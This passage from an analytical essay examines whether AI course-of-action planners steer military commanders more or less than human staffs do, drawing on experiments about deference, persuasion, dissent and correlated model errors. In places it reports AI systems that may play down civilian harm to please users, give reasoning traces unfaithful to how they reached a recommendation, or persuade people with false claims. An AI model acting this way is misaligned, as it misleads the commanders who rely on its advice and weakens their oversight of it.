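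The claim about straw-man options is an inference from the software's speed, and it doesn't assume that anyone intends to deceive. If a user asks for three options and the system can produce only one good one, the other two may be filler written as smoothly as the good one.

Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, also gives a reason for the third premise, that commanders will trust the machine. He thinks COA-GPT's scores can give commanders a "false illusion of objectivity and control". A plan that destroys the most enemy units can look best even if an encirclement would have achieved more with less fighting. He compares this to the body counts that the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. But the comparison also supports the inherited answer, because human units reported those counts and often inflated them, misleading their superiors.

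The fourth premise implies that the effect grows over time. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the Army's Command and General Staff School, base it on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it (*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, 2026). They argue that a commander who repeatedly accepts the machine's choice forms a habit, and that his judgment can weaken even if every choice was correct. If they are right, an experiment run in a unit's first week with an AI planner would understate the planner's steering power in the third year. They still think an officer who ignores a useful tool may lack prudence, and they recommend training against overreliance. In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) similarly proposes planning exercises with compulsory periods of reflection.

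The three captains who described their Fort Polk rotation for the Modern War Institute prefer a rule that prohibits AI from writing the commander's intent or choosing the decisive operation without explicit human validation. They want brigades to adopt it before operational pressure tests it. In their view, AI used past its proper boundary would "corrupt the very process it is meant to support". Their proposal comes closest to a call to bar AI from drafting options, since the decisive operation is the core of most courses of action. But it doesn't commit them to the amplified answer. An officer who thought AI would steer a commander exactly as much as a staff does could still insist that options be written by someone the commander can hold responsible.

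### The weakened answer

1. A drafter's power depends on what it costs the commander to reject the set, and on how much he doubts that a better option exists.
2. An AI planner can write another set in minutes, from different assumptions if he likes, and a rival planner can write one too.
3. The software can keep every instruction, draft and discarded option, so that somebody can check what a set left out.
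4. Commanders will use these advantages.
5. So steering power falls.

The agenda-setter model gives this answer a good deal of support. The commander who wanted 40 and was offered 70 needed a two-thirds chance of getting his ideal to justify a redraft that lost him 20 points. If a redraft loses him 1 point, a chance of just over one in thirty is enough. But this assumes that the second set will contain the 40. If the planner left out the 40 because of a tilt, it may do so again and mislead the commander a second time.

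Those who promote the software emphasise how many options it offers. Amar Marathe of the Army Research Laboratory said in the DVIDS release that COA-GPT lets leaders "generate and compare" options. He added that the Army is arming soldiers with AI rather than replacing them. Gallitelli doubts the scores but expects such a system to write dozens of courses of action when a human staff has time for two or three. Colonel John Ohlund, quoted in Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, welcomed an even larger increase because it "gives commanders options", though these were options for strikes rather than courses of action for a brigade. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best software in a later experiment also produced mostly viable options.

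Another proposal would make redrafting routine. Asia Times describes an "Adaptive Staff Model" in which AI agents and people keep revising the plan, so that the staff's main product becomes "a menu of options" for the commander to refine. No set of options would be final, so a drafter would gain less from controlling any one set, but whoever maintains the menu would still control which options appear on it.

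These people promise speed and breadth. None of them says that commanders will be harder to steer, which is an inference from those promises. Two dozen options may even leave a commander more dependent on whoever ranks them, because he can't study them all. The drafter would then lose influence over which options exist but regain it by comparing the options and recommending one.

The third premise, about records, is supported by people who disagree about much else. Kovite thinks AI that can explain itself could be more transparent than human thinking, and so easier to correct. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve logs and readable traces of a system's reasoning. They also suggest that contracts could require those traces to be faithful, which implies that a trace might not reflect how the system reached its recommendation. A log of discarded options would still be useful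 when the stated reasons were unreliable, and a human staff that dropped the ford at two in the morning may have no record of doing so.

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) offers first-hand testimony that the power is weakened, but also a warning against that answer. He is a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, where the staff used language models to describe the command's purpose. The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and conduct diplomacy, and every description favoured one role at the expense of others. Because new descriptions took almost no effort, the planners could produce several and see where each one failed. Denzel says this exposed plans that "only appear distinct", which should make a straw-man option easier to spot.

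He warns that the same software makes balanced, defensible plans so easy to produce that a headquarters can brief one before anyone has decided what matters most. He writes that headquarters now lack "the willingness to say no", which directly challenges the fourth premise. In his account, the planners compared the competing descriptions themselves, then recommended that the commander accept three separate roles rather than offering him a choice among the descriptions. The ease of producing alternatives may have reduced the software's influence on the planners without reducing their influence on the commander.

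### How all three could be right

All three answers can be true if steering power varies with the situation. Suppose a commander's staff had a steering power of 25 percentage points. With an AI planner, he has time to ask for extra sets of options in half his decisions, and the planner's steering power falls to 10 points. In the other half, he is under pressure and accepts the first set, and the planner's steering power rises to 40 points. The average is still 25. A researcher would find the staff's power inherited by looking only at the average, amplified by looking only at the hurried decisions, and weakened by looking only at the unhurried ones.

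Cumulative steering can still rise. For example, ten headquarters might make 40 decisions each, with six of the human staffs leaning toward bold plans and four toward cautious ones. All ten might then get the same AI planner, one that favors bold plans.

| Drafter | Steering power | Decisions moved toward bold plans | Decisions moved toward cautious plans | Net shift toward boldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
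| Ten human staffs | 25 points | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| One AI planner | 25 points | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One AI planner, cheap redrafts | 15 points | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| One AI planner, very cheap redrafts | 5 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |

With steering power unchanged, the net shift is five times as large. Easy redrafts would have to cut steering power by four-fifths, from 25 points to 5, to bring the shift back to its level under human staffs. The figures are invented, and the result depends on all ten headquarters sharing a tilt. But a commander could truthfully report that the software influences him less than his old staff did, even as the force as a whole became bolder than anyone had decided it should be.

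### Where the answers part

Five questions separate the three answers:

1. Deference: does a commander follow a recommendation more readily when he knows a machine wrote it? The inherited answer requires little difference. If officers distrust software, steering power could fall even where redrafts are expensive.
2. Dissent: do staff officers still argue over a draft that none of them wrote, and does the commander hear about it? If they attack it more freely than they would a colleague's work, the amplified answer loses one of its four frictions.
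3. Uniformity: do AI planners in different headquarters lean the same way, and do they do so more than human staffs who attended the same schools and learned the same doctrine?
4. The cost of alternatives: when another set takes minutes, do commanders ask for it, and does it differ from the first in more than wording?
5. Incentives: an officer's career can make him careful, but Talbert notes that career risk can also discourage officers from exercising judgment. An AI planner has no career, but its training may have taught it to please, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such a system might play down civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Which of these distorts an option set more?

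## Whether commanders defer more to a machine than to a staff

An experimenter can test deference directly by giving two groups of officers the same advice and telling only one group that it came from a machine. If commanders defer more to machines than to people, that group should follow the advice more often. Researchers have run versions of this test with cadets and soldiers, and the results mostly count against greater deference to machines.

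Soldiers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The established practice was to rely on the system's automated settings. Algorithm aversion is giving a machine's output less weight than it deserves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, a warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

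If the software is right nine times in ten and the staff seven times in ten, a sensible commander follows the software more often, so neither term applies just because a commander obeys or ignores a machine.

The usual measure is the weight on advice, or how far a person's judgment moves toward the adviser's:

weight on advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

Suppose a commander thinks his brigade needs 6 hours to reach the ford, and his staff says 10. If he settles on 7, he has moved one of the four hours toward the staff's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.25. A similar commander who gets the same 10-hour estimate from an AI planner might settle on 9, a weight of 0.75. If the adviser's estimate is as reliable as the commander's own and their errors are unrelated, the best answer is 8 hours, a weight of 0.5. In that case, the first commander gave his staff's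 estimate too little weight and the second gave the AI's too much.

The formula cannot be used when the adviser and the commander agree from the start, because there is no gap between their judgments to close. It also requires an initial judgment, which a commander who waits for the briefing may not have formed. When the advice is a choice rather than a number, experimenters usually count how often people switch to the adviser's answer.

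### What soldiers did with a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each person gave an answer, usually received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

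In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared them with 702 of the original respondents, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The groups changed their answers this often after hearing from each kind of adviser:

| What people heard about the adviser | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| It was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| It was a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
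| It had extensive testing and training | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| It was still in testing and training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Calling the adviser an AI made no significant difference in either group. Telling cadets that the adviser had been extensively tested nearly doubled how often they switched. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other one. Kahn and colleagues take the increase in switching as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence, but the cadets were responding to a one-sentence claim that a vendor could also make.

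The cadets did resist bad advice better than the civilians. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds in both groups. That figure is probably too high, because the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had nothing to change. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, comes to about 524 rounds, close to the 516 used to calculate the percentage. Kahn and colleagues say that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

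A much larger military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found clearer aversion to AI advice. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of an AI targeting system. They tended to discount its recommendations, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced this aversion and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

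One reader who commented on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether the soldiers behaved differently because they were being observed. Press reports had suggested that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the military used Lavender at the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the deference came from the rules of engagement, and an experiment on individual operators wouldn't detect it.

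Surveys of more senior officers also show caution. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in hypothetical AI technologies used in a large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." The survey measured stated attitudes, and no officer had to accept or reject a recommendation. An AI planner leaves the decision with the commander, so it resembles the shared-control systems that these officers trusted more. Having that control may reassure officers and make them more willing to accept the planner's recommendations.

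The best evidence of deference comes from a wargame. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a planning team at the US Army War College in July 2025 that had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first, and it asked Donovan for a plan as soon as they allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw thirty minutes into play, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to adjust. In another exercise that month, student strategists responding to a Chinese cyberattack ended up with a far less aggressive policy than the software first recommended.

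Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Neither game had a second team that got the same advice from a human planner. Such a team might also have defended a flawed plan, since people also excuse their decisions by saying a colonel approved them.

The amplified answer holds only if commanders give a machine's work at least as much authority as a staff's. The cadets gave it about as much, while the Israeli personnel seem to have given it less, at least when civilians were at risk. But both groups judged aircraft or targets one at a time and were not given a set of courses of action. Kahn and colleagues also couldn't test for errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a commander might never ask about the ford because the software didn't list it.

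Deference may also grow as AI planners improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Commanders could find it harder to doubt a planner that has been right for a year than the unfamiliar systems in these experiments.

### When the text itself persuades

The aircraft experiment kept the advice the same and changed the adviser it was attributed to. A machine could also gain influence by writing more persuasively than a staff, even if knowing that a machine wrote the advice has no effect on commanders.

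In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

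Most of the advantage seems to have come from speed. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

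A written briefing largely removes that handicap from the human side. A staff has hours to prepare its slides and can paste in material it wrote last week, which the experimenters didn't allow. The commander's reading time limits both drafters equally. The result therefore gives little reason to expect an AI planner's page to persuade more than a staff's page of the same length. It is more worrying for a commander who questions the planner in a chat window, because his position is much like that of the people in the experiment. The AI systems there were told to persuade, but a planner asked to defend its recommendation has a fairly similar task.

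A commander may be harder to persuade than a member of the public. The AI systems' lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, and a brigade commander knows a lot about river crossings. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, as a commander may trust his operations officer. People contacted again after five to ten months had kept only 1.9 points of an initial 12.9-point shift toward the AI's position, but the effect would fade too late to help a commander who has to decide within an hour.

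False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and how much people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false. If commanders are no better at spotting false claims, a wrong march time in a fluent paragraph will steer them about as much as a correct one.

### Questioning a colonel and questioning a planner

A commander can judge a staff officer by more than a written recommendation. He can order a colonel to defend the plan, notice hesitation, and remember that the colonel's last two estimates were too optimistic.

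A commander can question an AI planner at any hour and ask it basic things without embarrassment. It is less clear how much he learns from the answers, because the reasons the planner gives may not be the ones that produced its recommendation, which is also true of a human staff officer. If the planner answers with thirty plausible claims, questioning it may increase its influence on the commander instead of testing its recommendation.

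Hesitation is harder to detect in a planner's writing. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested hedged less than the humans did, and the captains at Fort Polk found errors in text that expressed no doubt. Software can also show uncertainty as a number. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using visual puzzles that the AI got right 60 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5 percent of its errors, compared with 16.2 percent for people who read a language model's written explanation. With only 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

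On logic questions from the American law school entrance test, people who read the model's explanations corrected 47.5 percent of its errors, compared with 35 percent for people who saw probabilities and 36.2 percent for people who read explanations by human experts. They also followed more of its correct answers, but still failed to correct more than half of its errors. A course of action is partly a map and partly an argument, so a commander might need probabilities for the map and an explanation for the argument.

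AI planning software could in principle have a better track record than any colonel, because it can log its forecasts in every headquarters that uses it. That record is useful only if the version that produced it is still in use. Without a track record, a commander may rely on a claim about testing, as the cadets did.

Overruling a colonel can cause friction with someone the commander still has to work with, which isn't a risk when he overrules software. But a superior may have told subordinate brigades to use the AI planner. Lushenko found that officers trusted AI more when it was subject to regulation, and suggests that approval from Congress may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. A commander might similarly feel safer following an officially approved planner than explaining why he ignored it.

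Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI recommendations shorten the time available to intervene (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a late human override is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's mistake in combat.

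Experiments on time pressure suggest that hurried people stick with whatever came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two of them. In one, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to adjust enough when it was wrong. In the other, people made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with less time were less likely to switch to it. None of the participants were experts, but if commanders behave the same way, a rushed commander who reads the AI's options before forming his own view will lean toward them, and one who has already chosen will be less likely to switch.

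### Withholding or delaying the recommendation

The simplest remedy is to let the software supply information and options but no recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues tested something close to this with 35 clinicians, who had limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with an AI summary and a recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. A summary alone was not significantly better than no AI, but it also wasn't significantly worse than a summary with a recommendation, so the study doesn't show how much the recommendation added. Neither kind of help slowed the clinicians down.

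Removing the recommendation can therefore cost a commander some good advice. It also leaves the drafter's other three channels of influence open.

Another remedy is to make the commander record a provisional choice before he sees the machine's. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then see an AI's answer, then read or view an explanation. They knew the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. Seeing its answer raised their own accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent, only a third of the way to the AI's. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8 percent, but people were more confident. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to a conflicting one from the AI.

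This study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show how much of the stubbornness came from committing early. Mastrianni and colleagues review other experiments, which found that delaying the recommendation or asking for a provisional decision can reduce acceptance of AI advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Users also rated systems that did this as less useful. A commander who writes down his choice first gets some protection from a bad planner but ignores a good one more often.

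The AI can also comment on the commander's own reasoning. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people adjusted an investment portfolio with two kinds of assistant. One recommended funds, and the other asked them to write out their plan and then commented on it. The commenting assistant led to slightly better decisions and fitted people's thinking better, but it took more mental effort and gave them fewer new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred. In an earlier aviation study that Reicherts and colleagues describe, pilots over-relied on the AI less often when it gave them continuous support, such as pointing out constraints at nearby airports, than when it recommended an airport. Combining the two made their decisions faster.

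Army planning already has a place for this in the commander's own analysis. Wilcox and Metcalf likewise want people to think a problem through before taking it to the software. A delay alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the team in the War College game had to wait for Donovan and still became attached to the first plan it produced. A commander would have to use the wait to write down his own plan. He would still need someone to suggest options he hadn't thought of, because if he plans to cross a river by bridge and asks only for comments, he may get improvements to that plan without learning that he could ford the river instead.

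## What is lost when no staff argues over the draft

A human staff usually argues about its options before the commander sees them. Much of the argument rests on running estimates, which each section keeps for its own field. War on the Rocks calls the running estimate the basic unit of staff work, because a section uses it to turn raw information into a judgment the commander can use. For the brigade at the river, the intelligence section tracks the enemy battalion, the logistics section tracks fuel and trucks, and the engineers track the depth of the water, whether or not anyone has proposed a plan. If a draft rules out the ford as too deep, the engineer can check that against his own figure. Running estimates therefore help the staff catch factual errors, including those that wrongly rule out an option.

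Facts can't settle every staff dispute, such as whether a supply risk is "moderate" or "high". A logistics officer who argues for "high" and loses can record a non-concurrence. On a written staff paper, he gives his reasons and the officer who wrote the paper has to answer them, so the commander can read the objection as well as the recommendation. In a hurried planning session, he is more likely to object aloud, and the commander may hear about it only if someone mentions it at the briefing.

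The chief of staff, or the executive officer in a brigade, reconciles the sections' work. He can spot a conflict that no section would notice alone, such as two parts of a plan that need the same trucks on the same night. But he can also hide a real disagreement from the commander, for example by listing a risk as "moderate" on the slide when one section rated it low and another rated it high.

An officer who can't get his objection into the briefing may still warn the commander privately. He can say things that would be awkward on a slide, for instance that nobody worked seriously on two of the three options. A private warning depends on the commander's trust in him and leaves no record for anyone else to check.

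Nobody seems to have counted how often rank stops officers from objecting, but group pressure can silence people even without rank. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes Solomon Asch's experiment, in which everyone else in the room gave the same plainly wrong answer to an easy question. Participants went along with it in 37 percent of trials on average. They faced only peers, whereas a captain who objects may be contradicting the major who writes his evaluation. The fair comparison for an AI planner is therefore a staff that sometimes keeps quiet.

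### Why the commander needs to hear the argument

In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George developed a theory of this kind of argument, which he called multiple advocacy. He wanted presidents to hear advisers argue for different policies, rather than receive one recommendation after the advisers had settled their differences. He set three conditions. The advocates need roughly equal resources, including information, analytical help, standing with the president and skill at persuasion. The president has to take part in the debate and oversee it. The advocates also need enough time to answer one another.

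George also wanted someone he called a custodian to look after the process. The custodian would strengthen the weaker side, find an advocate for an unpopular option and arrange independent checks on the facts, without pushing a policy of his own. An executive officer who reconciles the sections and then chooses the recommendation doesn't meet that standard, so ordinary staff work falls short of George's model even without AI.

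When an AI planner makes the case for both the bridge and the ford, it writes both from one reading of the intelligence. This is not multiple advocacy, even if the two cases are equally detailed. If the planner has misread the river's depth, its case for the ford will be weak, and no advocate of the ford will be there to ask why. According to George, advice can fail when only an option's supporters examine its assumptions. Software that drafts, simulates and scores its own plan comes close to this, unless someone else supplies the simulation's assumptions.

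### Sincere and assigned objections

A commander can tell the AI to object, much as organisations have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred choice. Psychologists have compared this practice with authentic dissent, in which people object because they disagree.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of two such experiments. In one, people sat at a table in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. The experimenters chose a case in which everyone favoured a low award, and they scripted all the messages each person received. Some people saw no dissent, some saw one member argue for a high award out of conviction, and others saw the same arguments from a member the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

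Afterwards, people listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent produced the most ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the view they already held. The assigned objection seems to have made them more sure of themselves.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it mattered what the devil's advocate really believed. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the dissenter typed identical comments in every condition. The others knew that the devil's advocate believed her argument, knew that she believed the opposite, or didn't know what she believed. None of these three versions significantly changed the solutions people later suggested. Only the authentic dissenter led them to suggest more solutions,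 and more creative ones.

An AI told to find fault with a plan resembles a devil's advocate. The commander knows that he asked for the objection and that the software would have defended the plan if he had asked for that. Better arguments may not help much, because Nemeth and colleagues kept the words the same and still found a difference between sincere dissent and devil's advocacy. The commander also learns nothing from winning the AI over. Nemeth makes a similar point about people in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, saying that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

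These experiments measured thoughts and suggestions, though, not whether a group chose well. Dissent also has a simpler use, supplying a fact that others have missed. If an AI objects that the river is only 80 centimetres deep at the ford, the engineer can measure it, so the AI's sincerity doesn't matter. AI can probably provide this kind of dissent on demand, as long as somebody checks it. It is much less clear that an AI objection can make a commander doubt a decision he has already made.

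Different kinds of assigned objection also have different effects. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate and others used dialectical inquiry, in which the objector also offers a rival proposal. The devil's-advocate groups came up with better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan. A commander with time might therefore ask the AI to attack the plan's assumptions, but might ask for a counterplan when in a hurry.

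An officer can also come to believe an objection that was assigned to him. When the executive officer at Fort Polk put AI-generated questions to his staff, a section chief could read one, agree with it and press the point with the commander out of conviction. This only works if the headquarters still has a section chief who knows enough to recognise a good question.

### Asking several AI systems

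Another approach is to include people who already disagree instead of assigning someone to object. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, everyone had favoured the same option beforehand, while in others one member had favoured a different one. These mixed groups searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups with a devil's advocate. The nearest equivalent would be a second AI planner that writes its own options from the division's order before it sees the first planner's set.

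Advice from several systems could also be more accurate. Suppose three AI advisers are each right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 78 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, and the commander gains nothing but a false impression of independent agreement.

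Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people respond to advice from panels of one, three or five AI advisers. They recruited 348 people online, 260 of whom took part in this comparison. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. For each prediction, they answered, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and answered again. Every adviser was right exactly 70 percent of the time.

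Accuracy was slightly higher with three advisers than with one on two of the three questions. Average accuracy on the income question was 73.7 percent with three advisers and 70.6 percent with one, and median accuracy on the dating question was 68 percent with three and 64 percent with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending question. Accuracy with five advisers was not significantly higher than with one on any of the three questions.

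Agreement among the advisers had a stronger effect. When people had the right answer and the majority of a three-member panel was wrong, they often gave way, especially if the panel was unanimous:

| Prediction | Kept the right answer against a unanimous panel | Kept the right answer when one adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

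One dissenting adviser seems to have made people much more confident in their own judgment. It also made them ignore good advice. On the income question, people who were wrong switched to a correct majority 90 percent of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46 percent when it was split. Some of this may come from the cases themselves, because Tsuchiya and Baba didn't choose at random when the advisers would disagree. When five advisers split three to two, people were no more accurate after reading the advice than before.

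Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could copy an AI many times to create an "artificial majority". A headquarters could create one by accident if its intelligence, logistics and operations sections each asked the same model about the ford. The commander might then mistake one model's opinion for agreement among three sections.

The advisers in this experiment were also unusually varied. They were small statistical models called decision trees, which Tsuchiya and Baba selected to be equally accurate but to differ on individual cases. GPT-4o only wrote up their reasons. Separate language models often agree with each other much more than these advisers did, including when they are wrong.

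In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying a second planner from another vendor may therefore help less as both planners improve.

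Shared errors also weaken a model as a reviewer. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, the markers gave less accurate models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. If a planning model rules out the ford because it mistakes a wheeled vehicle's wading depth for a tank's, a reviewing model that makes the same mistake will approve the decision.

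The models in that research are now old. Newer ones may share fewer errors or more, but they still differ widely in accuracy. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 current models. The best answered 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the worst 57.7 percent. If a headquarters polled models as uneven as these, the weaker ones could outvote the best. It might do better to ask only the best model, if it knew which one that was.

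Kim and colleagues didn't give the same multiple-choice questions to a group of human experts, so their results can't show that models share more errors than a staff does. Multiple-choice questions also can't reveal whether two planners would leave out the same option. But inventing a course of action is at least partly a creative task, and Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

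### Reviewers that are steered by the set

How the options are presented may also steer an AI that reviews them. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave language models a game that earlier researchers had given to people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can first pay to see what is in them. In some rounds, one basket is the default.

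People chose that basket 51 percent of the time without the default and 88 percent of the time with it, an increase of 37 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it almost every time when it was the default, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about as often as people did. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took the suggestion 37 percent of the time, and the models took it 62 to 99 percent of the time. Suggestions made after the player had chosen had mixed effects, and two models accepted them less often than people did.

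AI companies have since replaced all these models with newer ones that may be harder to sway. A headquarters can also easily guard against the problem. A staff's recommendation works much like a default, so the reviewer should assess the options before seeing the recommendation.

Even without a recommendation, the other options in the set can influence the reviewer. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial AI model that gives a probability for each option on a list. They asked it to sort texts such as bank customers' queries into categories, then added one more category to the list. This should not have changed the odds between the right category and its closest rival. In their two main sets of queries, those odds typically moved by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, depending on the category they added. The odds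 moved by a factor of two to three in a small language model that read the whole list in its prompt.

Adding a category that resembled the wrong answer made the model assign that answer less probability, whereas a decoy in the human experiments drew people toward the option it resembled. If AI reviewers treat plans in the same way as the model treated categories, a weak bridge crossing added as filler could make the good bridge crossing look better to the commander and slightly worse to the reviewer. The reviewer would then disagree because of the filler option rather than a flaw in the plan. Sorting bank queries is very different from comparing river crossings, though, and most of the added categories left the model's final choice unchanged. On one set of queries, an ordinary extra category changed the top choice in about 5 or 6 percent of cases.

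Rajput and colleagues almost eliminated the effect by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each category, but Jev then picked the right category 8.7 percentage points less often. A headquarters could similarly have an AI reviewer judge each course of action separately against the mission, but it would lose some of the benefit of comparing them. The reviewer still wouldn't detect that the ford was missing unless it wrote its own options first, and a reviewer that tends to overlook the same options as the planner might omit the ford too.

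### Smaller staffs and staffs that only review

Some reformers want to use AI to make headquarters much smaller. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), writing for the CSIS Futures Lab, a think-tank programme in Washington, argue that the 200-year-old "Napoleonic" staff is too slow. They would replace it with smaller command elements that use AI to decide faster than China can. This is still mostly a plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the US military's AI consists mainly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

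An article in War on the Rocks makes a more careful proposal. The deepest cuts would fall on headquarters staff who collect data, assemble briefings and keep running estimates current. It would largely spare those who coordinate this information and are accountable for it, especially officers with the experience to challenge what the software produces. A small headquarters is easier to move and hide. In the article's main example, an Air Force trial, evaluators rated 97 percent of the software's solutions viable, compared with 48 percent of the human planners'. Experienced operators still had to find the hidden assumptions that made some of the software's options unworkable.

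The proposal addresses the dissent that disappears when people leave. It does less about the dissent that disappears when the people who stay no longer write the draft. An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose the draft gives a wrong march time to the ford, and each officer has the same independent chance, p, of noticing the error and objecting. With n officers:

chance that somebody objects = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

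Suppose an ordinary officer who helped build the estimates has a 30 percent chance of catching an error, a very experienced one has a 45 percent chance, and officers who only review a finished draft are half as likely to catch it.

| Staff | Officers build the estimates | Officers only review the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary officers | 88% | 62% |
| Three ordinary officers | 66% | 39% |
| Three very experienced officers | 83% | 53% |

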